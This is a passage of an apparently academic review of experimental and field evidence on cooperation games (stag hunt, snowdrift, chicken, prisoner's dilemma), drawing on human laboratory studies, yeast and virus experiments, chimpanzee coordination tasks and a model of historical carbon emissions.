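An optimist tries for the highest payoff in the table and so responds only to greed, while a pessimist avoids the lowest and so responds only to fear. An optimist will therefore hunt deer but refuse to shovel snow, and a pessimist will do the opposite. Someone can look cooperative in one game and selfish in the other while following the same rule.

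The last column of the first table shows how much cooperation to expect if all members of the first four groups followed their rule exactly and the undefined players chose at random. The expected figure is within six percentage points of the real one in every game. The researchers found the same five groups when they left out up to 55% of the participants, and the groups did not differ noticeably in age or sex.

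The envious group is the largest and the hardest to explain from the payoff tables. With R = 10, T = 8, S = 6 and P = 5, the game is harmony in money because cooperating always earns more than defecting, yet these players defect. One explanation is that they want to finish ahead of their partner. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives a lead of 0 and defecting gives a lead of T − S. Against a defector, cooperating gives a lead of S − T and defecting gives 0. Measured in leads, greed and fear both equal T − S, so defecting is the dominant choice whenever T is greater than S, and this group followed that rule.

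This problem affects every experiment below, because experimenters control only the money. Small stakes may make it worse. In Barcelona the most common payout was two lottery tickets, so people gave up very little by trying to beat their partner. Participants also got little practice with any one game, so the experiment measured how people approach a new situation and could not show which equilibrium they would eventually reach.

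### Three stag hunts with the same barrier

Experimenters have people play the same game many times to see which choice they settle on. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, 2001) used three games in which deer is the better choice only if the partner is more than 80% likely to hunt deer too. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds, with random partners from their own group. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined these data with those of seven other experiments and compared the first round with the eighth, the last round that all the experiments included.

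| R | T | P | S | Barrier | Chose deer in round 1 | Chose deer in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 35 | 40 | 0 | 80% | 53% | 31% |
| 45 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| 45 | 42 | 12 | 0 | 80% | 75% | 71% |

(The last row includes a later experiment with equivalent payoffs. In the first game P is higher than T, so it is a stag hunt only by a looser definition than R > T ≥ P > S.)

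In all three games, the share of deer hunters started below the barrier, so hare earned more on average, and the share fell. It fell much further in the first game than in the third. The games differ in how much a player loses by making the worse choice. If half the others hunt deer, hare earns 15 points more than deer in the first game, 7.5 more in the second and 4.5 more in the third. Battalio and colleagues called this difference the optimization premium. The replicator equation also predicts a faster fall when the premium is larger.

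The averages don't show how much the groups differed. By round 8, the share of players who hunted deer in the second game ranged from 13% to 88% across groups, so at least one group had crossed the barrier and others were far below it.

But the three games also differ in how risky hare is. It earns either 35 or 40 in the first game, which makes it almost free of risk, and either 12 or 42 in the third. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* describes an experiment that separated the effect of risk from that of the premium. Changing the relative riskiness of the two actions while keeping the premium the same shifted choices sharply, but raising the premium while keeping relative riskiness the same had no effect. This suggests that people reacted more to the spread of payoffs in each row than to the average difference, which is the only thing the replicator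 equation contains.

### Stag hunts that change every round

Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio got a very different result in *Strategic Similarity and Emergent Conventions* (2000) by changing the value of the hare in every round.

| | Partner chooses deer | Partner chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Deer** | 370 | 0 |
| **Hare** | y | y |

The experimenters drew y at random from 1 to 369, so the barrier, y/370, ranged from almost 0 to almost 100%. They also added a random bonus of up to 50 points to all the payoffs and kept swapping the positions of the two actions, so that players could not just repeat their last choice. Hare is risk-dominant when y is above 185, but every group that settled on a convention chose to hunt deer.

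In *Coordination and Transfer*, Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) repeated the experiment with twelve groups of eight. On average, people chose deer 85% of the time in the first fifteen rounds and 88% in the last fifteen. Eight groups chose it at least 80% of the time at the end, and four of those chose it every time. No group settled on hare or on the risk-dominant action.

The high starting level probably explains much of this. If 85% of a group hunt deer in every round, hunting deer is the better choice whenever a hare is worth less than about 315, which is true in roughly 85% of rounds. The effect of an occasional bad round does not last, because the next round has a new barrier. In the experiments by Battalio and colleagues, by contrast, a group that started below the barrier faced the same barrier 75 times.

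The follow-up started when Cooper asked whether people who had learned to hunt deer would also coordinate in a larger group. Van Huyck thought they would, Cooper thought they would not, and they bet five dollars on it. In the larger game, each of eight players picks a number from 1 to 7. Everyone does best if all pick 7, but a high number pays badly if even one other player picks a low one. In the session that settled the bet, both groups learned to hunt deer and then quickly retreated to the safe choice in the new game.

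They later explained this with arithmetic. If each person is 80% likely to cooperate, a hunter with one partner can be 80% confident, but a hunter in a group of eight needs all seven others to cooperate, and the chance of that is only 21%. For the main experiment they therefore used more forgiving games, in which a player had to match the lowest number chosen by the others in some rounds and a higher-ranked number in other rounds. People who had played stag hunts first chose higher numbers than those who had not, especially in groups that had settled on deer. These players seem to have learned to look for the equilibrium that is best for everyone, since the number of actions and the payoffs were both unlike those of the stag hunt.

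This habit does not extend to every game. In *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games* (2017), Duffy and Fehr used a payoff table that is a stag hunt when T is between 10 and 20 and a prisoner's dilemma when T is above 20, with everything else unchanged. Groups that had played the stag hunt efficiently did not go on to cooperate once greed returned in the prisoner's dilemma, although they played both games repeatedly. The shared reward theory predicts something similar when a sponsor stops paying.

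### How well the barrier predicts choices

Dal Bó and colleagues combined eight experiments with 970 participants in all. People hunted deer more often when the barrier was lower, and this relationship was stronger in round 8 than in round 1. Risk dominance predicted their choices less well. In games where hunting deer was not risk-dominant, the share of participants hunting deer in round 8 ranged from 0 to 100% across sessions.

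Most of those experiments used barriers between 67% and 80%, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new one with a wider range. Participants saw sixteen stag hunts on the screen at once, all with R = 90 and P = 60 but with different values of T and S. They played all sixteen with a new partner in each of fifteen rounds. The table shows seven of the games.

| T | S | Barrier | Chose deer in round 1 | Chose deer in round 15 |
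|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

If the game is bistable, the share of deer hunters should move away from the barrier, and it did in thirteen of the sixteen games. In the other three, the share started between 1 and 19 percentage points above the barrier but fell. To keep hunting deer, people seem to need somewhat more confidence that others will do the same than the money payoffs require. However, the averages combine four sessions, which sometimes moved in opposite directions. In the game with T = 25 and S = 10, deer hunting rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

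The experiment gives little support to the idea that dislike of risk explains the extra caution. In half of the sessions with sixteen games, points raised a player's chance of winning a fixed prize of 35 dollars. A player who only wants the best chance of the prize should then maximise expected points, however much they dislike risk. Behaviour was nearly the same as in the sessions that paid money directly. The pessimists in Barcelona may therefore have been cautious more because they doubted their partners than because they disliked risk.

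People also behaved differently when they played only one game per round. With T = 65 and S = 20, the share of deer hunters fell to 20% when this was one of sixteen games, but when it was the only game, the share started higher and rose. Dal Bó and colleagues first suspected that sixteen games were too much to think about, so they made the single game harder by giving it five actions, but the results barely changed. They then examined whether neighbouring games on the screen influenced choices. Whatever the cause, the same payoffs and barrier can lead to different outcomes in different settings, so a barrier calculated from a payoff table is at best a rough guide to what people will do.

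### Meeting the same partner again

Most of these experiments change partners to imitate single encounters. This only partly works, because in a group of eight that plays 75 rounds, each pair meets about eleven times. Dal Bó and colleagues noticed that among experiments with a barrier of 80%, people hunted deer more often in those where the same two people could expect to meet more often. *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, by Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues, describes a 2014 experiment by Feltovich and Oda in which players had incomplete information about the payoffs. Fixed pairs often coordinated more, and sooner, than people who kept changing partners.

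Playing repeatedly with the same partner changes the stag hunt in two ways. A player can hunt deer for a few rounds, even at a loss, in the hope that the partner will notice and follow. Each player also learns what the other tends to do, which removes much of the doubt that makes the game difficult. Cooperation between fixed partners is therefore weak evidence that strangers would cooperate.

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) compares a learning model with an experiment of this type. In the model, two players who do not know the payoffs start by choosing deer half the time. After each round, each player becomes more likely to repeat the action they just chose, by an amount that depends on how much that action has earned so far. Hare always earns something, while deer earns nothing unless both choose it, so fast learners can get stuck on hare before they discover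 what deer is worth. When joint deer hunting earned four times as much as hare, the fastest learners ended up hunting deer together in about half of the simulations, and very slow learners in about 90%. Occasional mistakes also helped, as long as players made them no more than about 30% of the time.

In the experiment, 45 pairs moved two mice across a screen towards one of two rewards, whose values had the same ratio of four to one. Nobody told them the payoffs. Both players went for the stag in 56% of 5,186 rounds, both went for the hare in 27%, and they chose differently in 17%.

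This result is only loosely comparable to the model's, though the paper treats the two as similar. The simulated players chose without seeing each other, whereas each person could watch the partner's mouse move and change course. The model also predicts that pairs eventually always coordinate, but the real pairs still failed to coordinate in one round out of six. The 56% figure is close to the model's result for the fastest learners who never make mistakes, a case the paper itself considers unrealistic. The experiment shows that people can find the better equilibrium without knowing the rules, in a game where the barrier is only 25%.

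Two of the studies described earlier let players send messages, to test Aumann's claim that a promise to hunt deer is worthless if the speaker wants the partner to hunt deer whatever the speaker plans to do. Clark and colleagues found that most people announced deer, and hunted it if both had announced it. This raised cooperation when a hare was worth the same whatever the partner did. When a hare hunter gained from the partner's choice of deer, agreements to hunt deer were less common and hare remained frequent, which partly supports Aumann. Charness let only one player send a message. Messages led to frequent deer hunting if the sender wrote before choosing, but were much less effective if the sender had already chosen, as Farrell had expected.

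### Snowdrift and chicken

Experiments on snowdrift games test how much people cooperate and whether they can agree on who does the work. In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kümmerli and colleagues (2007) had pairs play either a repeated snowdrift game or a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and people cooperated consistently more in the snowdrift game. In both games, the successful players used strategies like tit-for-tat, or like Pavlov, which repeats a choice that went well and changes one that went badly. Both games were repeated, so the difference in cooperation must come from the payoffs. The level of cooperation is harder to interpret, since two drivers who meet every day can take turns or refuse to help someone who never shovels. The strangers in Barcelona also cooperated more in snowdrift games than in prisoner's dilemmas, but only modestly more (40% versus 29%).

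In *If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly*, Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013) put students into groups of five. Each student made one choice that applied to the snowdrift games with all four others. The payoffs were T = 1 + r, R = 1, S = 1 − r and P = 0, so the equilibrium share of cooperators was 1 − r. As r rose from 0.1 to 0.9, cooperation fell, as the theory predicts.

If j of the other four players in a group cooperate, a player gains 4(1 − r) − j by cooperating. At r = 0.2 this is positive as long as no more than three others cooperate, so a group in which people knew each other's roles would have four cooperators. At r = 0.8 it would have one. In the experiment, the most common number of cooperators was three at r = 0.2 (49% of groups) and one at r = 0.8.

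If everyone had cooperated independently with the equilibrium probability, only 20% of the groups at r = 0.2 would have had exactly three cooperators. At r = 0.8, 33% of the groups would have had no cooperators, but the actual share was about 20%. Players therefore seem to have sorted themselves into roles to some extent. At r = 0.9, a quarter of the students never cooperated.

Oprea and colleagues tested the prediction that roles emerge only if two populations meet each other. Their participants played hawk-dove in 120-second periods, could switch strategies at any moment, and earned points continuously. When everyone was in one population, behaviour came close to the mixed equilibrium. When the same people played in two populations that met only each other, one population moved clearly towards hawk and the other towards dove. Benndorf and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which people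 met members of both their own population and another, and the results largely agreed with their theory of when the populations specialise. These are some of the closest matches between evolutionary theory and human behaviour in either game, although continuous play with immediate feedback gives people an unusually good chance to learn.

A mediator can also assign the roles. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, gave players of chicken private recommendations and told them how often each combination of recommendations occurred. Without recommendations, people played close to the mixed equilibrium. With them, people followed a plan only if it was a correlated equilibrium, meaning that following it was a best reply when the partner followed it too, and if it also paid more than the Nash equilibria. They did not follow a plan with very high payoffs under which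 a player could gain by disobeying, or a correlated equilibrium that paid badly. Their failure to follow the low-paying plan is more surprising, because in theory nobody gains by being the only one to ignore it. It suggests that people also consider whether a plan is worth having before they trust others to follow it.

### Fines and rewards

Jiang and colleagues also let cooperators punish defectors. After each round, any cooperator could pay 1 point, and if at least one did, every defector in the group lost a fixed amount, which was 2 points in some sessions and 4 in others.

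At r = 0.2, where people cooperated readily, both fines raised cooperation by about the same amount, bringing the most common number of cooperators to four. But players earned less under the larger fine, averaging about 3.2 points per round compared with 3.5 under the smaller one. At r = 0.8, the larger fine worked much better than the smaller one. The most common number of cooperators rose from one without punishment to two with the small fine and three with the large one. The small fine also lowered average earnings from about 1.9 points to 1.5.

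A fine that always fell on defectors would have had a stronger effect. It would add its full amount to the gain from cooperating, which at r = 0.8 would become 2.8 − j with a fine of 2 and 4.8 − j with a fine of 4. The smaller fine should produce three cooperators, and the larger should make everyone cooperate. The fines in the experiment were uncertain because somebody had to pay to impose them. A cooperator who paid got nothing back in that round and could free-ride by leaving the punishing to others.

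This experiment does not test the shared reward theory, because it started from a snowdrift game, where fear is already absent, and penalised defectors rather than rewarding cooperators. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2015) studied a more closely related question in *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation*, but they used a mathematical model and simulations, with no human participants. In their model, punishing a whole group can stabilise full cooperation in both large and small groups, while rewarding a whole group does so only in small ones. They suggest that people and other animals react more strongly to punishment than to reward, but their model does not measure such reactions.

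*Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* provides the most relevant evidence. People cooperated much more often when they could make binding offers to pay each other, and equal offers were especially likely to lead to mutual cooperation. This supports the idea that a payment can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in which people then cooperate. But players who make an offer also reveal something about their intentions to their partner, which would not happen if an outside sponsor provided the reward.

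A direct test would have a sponsor raise the reward in small steps and then lower it, to see whether the direction matters in the 5-4-3-0 dilemma but not in the 5-3-1-0 dilemma.

The Barcelona results suggest that the sponsor in the 5-4-3-0 dilemma may not have to raise the reward to 3, which is necessary only if cooperators are rare at first. If 46% of people cooperate in any stag hunt, as they did in Barcelona, the sponsor only has to lower the barrier below 46%, and a reward of about 2.7 would be enough.

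## Evidence from microbes, animals and climate policy

Experimenters who give people a payoff table know which game the monetary payoffs define. Studies of yeast cells, wild animals and governments have no such table, so researchers have to infer the game from what they observe.

### Telling the games apart

The most direct way to tell the two games apart is to start several populations with different shares of cooperators and follow them. If they all converge on the same mixture, whether they start above or below it, the game is a snowdrift game. If cooperation takes over in populations that start above a certain share of cooperators and dies out in those that start below it, the game is a stag hunt.

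A quicker test uses only two starting points: a researcher adds a few defectors to a population of cooperators and a few cooperators to a population of defectors, then watches whether the newcomers spread. Greed lets rare defectors spread, and fear stops rare cooperators from spreading.

| | Rare cooperators spread | Rare cooperators die out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare defectors die out** | Harmony game | Stag hunt |
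| **Rare defectors spread** | Snowdrift game | Prisoner's dilemma |

The quick test can mislead when more than two individuals interact. In the three-player task that needs two contributors, with a cost of 0.4, rare contributors die out and rare non-contributors spread, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet a population that starts with half its members contributing settles with 72% contributing.

A single observed mixture is much weaker evidence. If two thirds of a population cooperate, it could be at the stable mixture of the example snowdrift game, or it could be moving toward full defection in the example stag hunt, where cooperation declines whenever it is below 75%. A sample that pools separate populations can show a mixture that exists in none of them, for example if two thirds of villages hunt only deer and the rest only hare. In The Scientist's *Cheating yeast help group*, the physicist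 Jeff Gore makes a similar point about a yeast study by other researchers. If the two types grow at different rates, their ratio will change, so one has to ask where the population is heading.

Interactions are harder to classify when individuals can vary how much they contribute. Hauert describes a continuous snowdrift game in which a player's benefit depends on both players' combined contributions, while their cost depends only on their own. Three of his examples have the same critical contribution, 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and differ only in how costs and benefits grow. In the first, everyone ends up contributing 0.6. In the second, the population approaches 0.6 and then splits into high and low contributors. In the third, contributions move away from 0.6, falling to zero if they start below it and rising to the maximum if they start far enough above it. An observer would probably think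 the third population was playing a stag hunt.

### Yeast that share sugar

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) ran the best-known test of this kind, on baker's yeast. The yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose but can live on sucrose if it makes invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into simple sugars. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* explains that the splitting happens near the cell wall, and that the cell that made the enzyme captures only about 1% of the sugar while the rest drifts away to other cells. Making the enzyme burdens the cell, so producers are cooperators.

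The researchers created a strain that does not make invertase and let it compete with producers. In most cases the two strains reached an equilibrium in which both persisted. *Games microbes play*, the summary of a 2010 talk on the work, adds that each strain outperformed the other when rare, which is the snowdrift result in the quick test.

The 1% that a producer keeps does not explain this by itself. Suppose each producer makes 1 unit of sugar, keeps 0.01 and adds 0.99 to a common pool that all cells share equally. If growth were proportional to sugar, producing would always add 0.01 to a cell's growth, and either every cell or none would produce, depending on the cost. The talk attributes the result to nonlinear benefits. If growth is, say, the square root of the sugar a cell gets, the extra 0.01 adds 0.1 to the growth of a lone producer but only 0.005 when all cells produce. The cost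 of producing then determines which game the cells play, as these invented numbers show.

| Cost of producing | Final share of producers | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.02 | 6% | Snowdrift game |
| 0.01 | 25% | Snowdrift game |
| 0.007 | 51% | Snowdrift game |
| 0.004 | All | Harmony game |

Gore and his colleagues could raise the real cost by rationing an amino acid that only the producing strain needed in its food. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* confirms that yeast can play all three games, depending on the cost of the enzyme and the share of sugar a producer captures.

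Glucose suppresses invertase production in yeast, so normal cells make the enzyme when they compete with non-producers and glucose is scarce. This resembles the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

The talk also reports that spatial structure always helped cooperation in these experiments, contrary to what Hauert and Doebeli's lattice simulations had predicted for some snowdrift games. The simulated players copied successful neighbours, whereas yeast cells reproduce by dividing, so the results may differ because of how strategies spread rather than because of the payoffs.

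Later work adds two complications. One is that a yeast population can do better with some non-producers than with producers alone, as MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. In the two-player games, this corresponds to a snowdrift game in which 2R is less than T + S. The other is that population size can change, although most models hold it constant. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* discusses an experiment that allowed such changes, in which populations either moved to stable coexistence or collapsed, depending on the starting mixture. This looks like the combination of a barrier and a stable mixture that can arise in larger groups, and an experimenter who tried only favourable starting mixtures would have seen an ordinary snowdrift game.

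A stable mixture does not prove that anyone is cooperating, either. *Negative frequency‐dependent interactions can underlie phenotypic heterogeneity in a clonal microbial population* describes yeast in a mixture of glucose and galactose, where each cell can switch on the genes for using galactose or leave them off. The researchers engineered one strain that always switched the genes on and one that always left them off, and each could invade the other. In ordinary yeast, some cells switch the genes on and others leave them off, although the cells are genetically identical. The payoffs favour whichever choice is rare, but neither choice obviously contributes to a joint task.

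### Payoffs measured in a virus

In 1999 the biologists Paul Turner and Lin Chao measured all four payoffs for Phi6, a virus that infects bacteria. Viruses inside the same cell share the products they need to reproduce. A virus that makes plenty of these products is a cooperator, and one that makes fewer but takes a larger share is a defector. Turner and Chao had grown Phi6 with several viruses infecting each cell, and it had evolved into a defector.

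Researchers let the evolved virus compete with its ancestor at five starting shares between 10% and 90%. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that the evolved virus was 1.99 times as fit as the ancestor when it was very rare and 1.28 times as fit when it was very common. Its advantage shrank as it spread, as a defector's does in a snowdrift game, but never disappeared, so the ancestor's share could not recover.

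For the remaining payoff, they let the two strains infect separate cells, so each virus shared a cell only with its own strain. The evolved virus had a fitness of 0.83 relative to the ancestor's 1. That gives T = 1.99, R = 1, P = 0.83 and S = 0.83/1.28 = 0.65, which is a prisoner's dilemma with strong greed (0.99) and weak fear (0.18). Each of its two critical comparisons depends on one measurement. P exceeds S because 1.28 is more than 1, and R exceeds P because 0.83 is less than 1.

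Turner and Chao noted that a more extreme kind of defector leads to a different game. Some virus particles have lost most of their genes and can reproduce only with the help of complete viruses. Two such particles alone in a cell cannot reproduce, so P is 0. A complete virus that shares a cell with one of them gets more than that, so both types persist.

*Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* (2003) describes a second experiment, in which Turner and Chao grew the ancestor under strictly clonal conditions. Each virus shared a cell only with its own relatives, so cooperation could evolve. When the resulting cooperators competed with the defectors, neither drove out the other. The payoffs had changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a snowdrift game because the cooperators themselves had evolved.

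Both experiments were interpreted as two-player games, which is a simplification. The first used an average of five viruses per cell, so if viruses infect cells at random, only about 8% of infected cells contain exactly two. *Collective action in an RNA virus* (2008) uses the 1999 data in a model of collective action instead, because the prisoner's dilemma assumes pairs and an all-or-nothing choice. The measurements show that the evolved virus wins at every starting share and that its victory lowers fitness, but many group games also have those two properties.

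### Chimpanzees with ropes and fruit

Researchers can't explain a game's rules to chimpanzees, but they can build the game out of food and equipment. Bullinger, Wyman and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in a Stag Hunt Game*, gave two chimpanzees each a modest food they could eat alone. Then a better food appeared that they could get only together. A chimpanzee that left its own food and found no partner lost both. The pairs coordinated on the better food in 91% of trials.

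Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game*, made the task harder for ten chimpanzees, eight of which had taken part before. They improved the safe food, removed the sounds that announced the better food, and put up a barrier that hid the partner in half the trials. Successful coordination fell to 53%. Individual chimpanzees still left the safe food 69% of the time. If partners had chosen independently, both would have left it in 48% of trials, only slightly below the observed rate of coordination.

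Four-year-old children did much better. In the hard version, 24 pairs succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with about 96% for 20 other pairs in the easy version. The difference was not statistically significant. In 48% of the hard trials and 4% of the easy ones, at least one child spoke before either left the safe food, typically to announce that the reward had arrived. The chimpanzees never communicated before deciding. But the hard version both raised the value of the safe food and reduced information, so the experiment cannot show how much each change mattered.

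In *Chimpanzees coordinate in a snowdrift game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Duguid and colleagues (2016) tested twelve chimpanzees in eleven pairs. Either animal could pull in a weighted tray that held food for both, or they could pull together. If neither pulled in time, the food fell out of reach. The pairs got the food in 96.7% of trials and pulled together in about 70%.

Both animals pulled in 79% of trials with the heavy tray (about 71 kg) and 60% with the light one (27 kg), although the researchers had expected more free-riding with the heavy tray. The animals still showed signs of strategy. With the heavy tray, they waited longer before pulling as a session went on, and the one that pulled first did more than half the work. A snowdrift game with only two actions can't represent this behavior, because it counts an animal that pulls only a little as a full cooperator.

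Duguid and colleagues question whether the subjects in earlier stag hunts by Brosnan and colleagues were playing the game that the apparatus represented. In those experiments, monkeys, chimpanzees and people chose between tokens without learning the payoffs first. All the species had trouble coordinating, perhaps because they did not understand what the tokens were worth. In Duguid and colleagues' own study, chimpanzees had to pass a test before each session by going for the better food when a partner was waiting and staying with the safe food when alone. Passing showed that they knew they needed a partner, but not that they thought about what the partner would do. They looked up from the safe food no more often when they could see the partner than when a barrier hid the view.

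Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues have similar doubts about the tray. Their chimpanzees first learned to pull alone and later practised pulling more than getting food without pulling, so some may not have realised they could free-ride. A partner's earlier pulls also had no effect on whether a chimpanzee pulled.

A follow-up, *Chimpanzees, bonobos and children successfully coordinate in conflict situations* (2017), tested ten chimpanzees and six bonobos with a stronger conflict of interest. The animal that pulled got one piece of fruit and the one that waited got four. Pairs got food in 98% of trials, and in nine of the sixteen pairs one animal did nearly all the pulling. The same animals also pulled in a second condition, in which pulling brought the four pieces, so the pattern may not reflect a convention about who does the work. Only two of the sixteen apes reliably pulled when pulling brought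 four pieces and waited when it brought one. The setup also differed from the standard snowdrift game because two animals that pulled at once could lose everything.

### Emissions since 1850

Scholars have described climate policy as a prisoner's dilemma, as chicken and as a coordination problem. Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss try to settle the matter with data in their 2026 preprint *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene*. Their model has two blocs of emitters. Each bloc has a probability of defecting, which means putting carbon-intensive growth first, and every year this probability shifts towards the action with the higher payoff, much as in the replicator equation. World emissions are proportional to the sum of the two probabilities. The researchers fitted the model to annual carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2022, once for each type of game, and scored its predictions for years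 left out of the fit.

| Game (higher scores are better) | Identical blocs | Different blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 151.7 | 158.5 |
| Chicken | 151.7 | No single solution |
| Stag hunt | −45.4 | 76.6 |
| Harmony game | −268.2 | −268.5 |

Banihashemi and colleagues conclude that the climate problem is one of free-riding, not coordination. Their comparison gives 99% of the weight to the prisoner's dilemma with different blocs, but it omits chicken with different blocs because the fitting procedure found two rival solutions for that game. These solutions scored 159.3 and 199.2, but only after the researchers had used the first results to narrow the model's assumptions, so the scores are hard to compare. With identical blocs, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken tie. The results therefore favour games with greed but provide little evidence on whether fear is also present, so the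 paper's claim that the world is "locked" in a prisoner's dilemma is too strong.

Even the case against the stag hunt depends heavily on the model's assumption that emissions are proportional to defection, which makes the low emissions of 1850 count as almost complete cooperation. In a stag hunt, a few defectors among cooperators die out, so defection could never have spread from that starting point. With identical blocs, the fitted model could avoid this problem only if greed were raised to almost exactly zero. But emissions in 1850 were low mainly because there was little industry. In a stag hunt, two blocs that had always been stuck in mutual defection would also have emitted more as their economies grew.

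The model rules out this explanation by holding the payoffs and the emissions per unit of defection constant for 173 years. Banihashemi and colleagues chose this because a changing carbon intensity could account for the variation that they want to explain through learning. They also acknowledge that two blocs cannot represent coalitions or the rise of China, and that they used a single global series. That series has only one starting point, so it cannot provide the test that worked for yeast.

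Aklin and Mildenberger, political scientists whom the preprint discusses, raise a more basic objection. They argue that countries base their climate policies on domestic conflicts, not on what other countries do. Banihashemi and colleagues reply that the incentive to free-ride may act through domestic politics. That is possible, but total emissions can't show whether one bloc's choices responded to the other's. Records of how individual countries changed their policies after others did would be better evidence.

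### Rival claims about the world

Doebeli and Hauert argue that biologists have relied too much on the prisoner's dilemma and that the snowdrift game often fits better. In his later chapter, Hauert writes that the prisoner's dilemma has surprisingly little empirical support, and that it is largely unresolved whether even the standard animal examples are prisoner's dilemmas. A meerkat on guard, for example, warns the others of predators but also gets a head start on finding shelter. Some bacteria secrete an enzyme that destroys penicillin. A bacterium near other producers does better if it doesn't make the enzyme, but without them it must make the enzyme to survive. *Why humans might help strangers* makes the same case for people and rejects the assumption that every social dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma.

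The argument is plausible wherever producers share in the benefit they create, but the game is a snowdrift only if a producer's share exceeds the cost of acting alone. Yeast producers capture some of their own sugar, yet they can still end up in a prisoner's dilemma if the cost of making the enzyme exceeds the benefit of that sugar. Hauert's examples show where to look for snowdrift games, but confirming them requires measurements like those on yeast and viruses.

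Researchers can also disagree about which game describes a single activity. Duguid and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees hunting monkeys are in a stag hunt, since each gives up time it could have spent finding other food. The 2017 study, which shares two authors with the 2014 one, describes it as a snowdrift game, at least when interests conflict, because a chimpanzee can hang back while others start the chase. Both descriptions may be right. If a hunt needs several chimpanzees but not all of them, it can have a barrier at low participation and, at higher participation, a stable mixture of chimpanzees that hunt and chimpanzees that hang back.

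Skyrms argues for the stag hunt as a model of the social contract, which is larger than a single hunt. His argument doesn't directly contradict Doebeli and Hauert, since a society can contain many snowdrift games and still face a stag hunt over its rules.

The two views do meet in Skyrms's argument about repetition, which starts from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the single encounter is this report's example snowdrift game instead. A player who cooperates until the partner defects then gets 2 in total against a permanent defector, while two permanent defectors get 0. Fear is therefore absent, and greed disappears once the chance of another round exceeds 1/4. With only these two strategies, repetition then produces a harmony game, and the problem of trust that Skyrms describes does not arise. His conclusion is more reliable for tasks like Hume's rowing boat, where a person who works alone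 achieves nothing.
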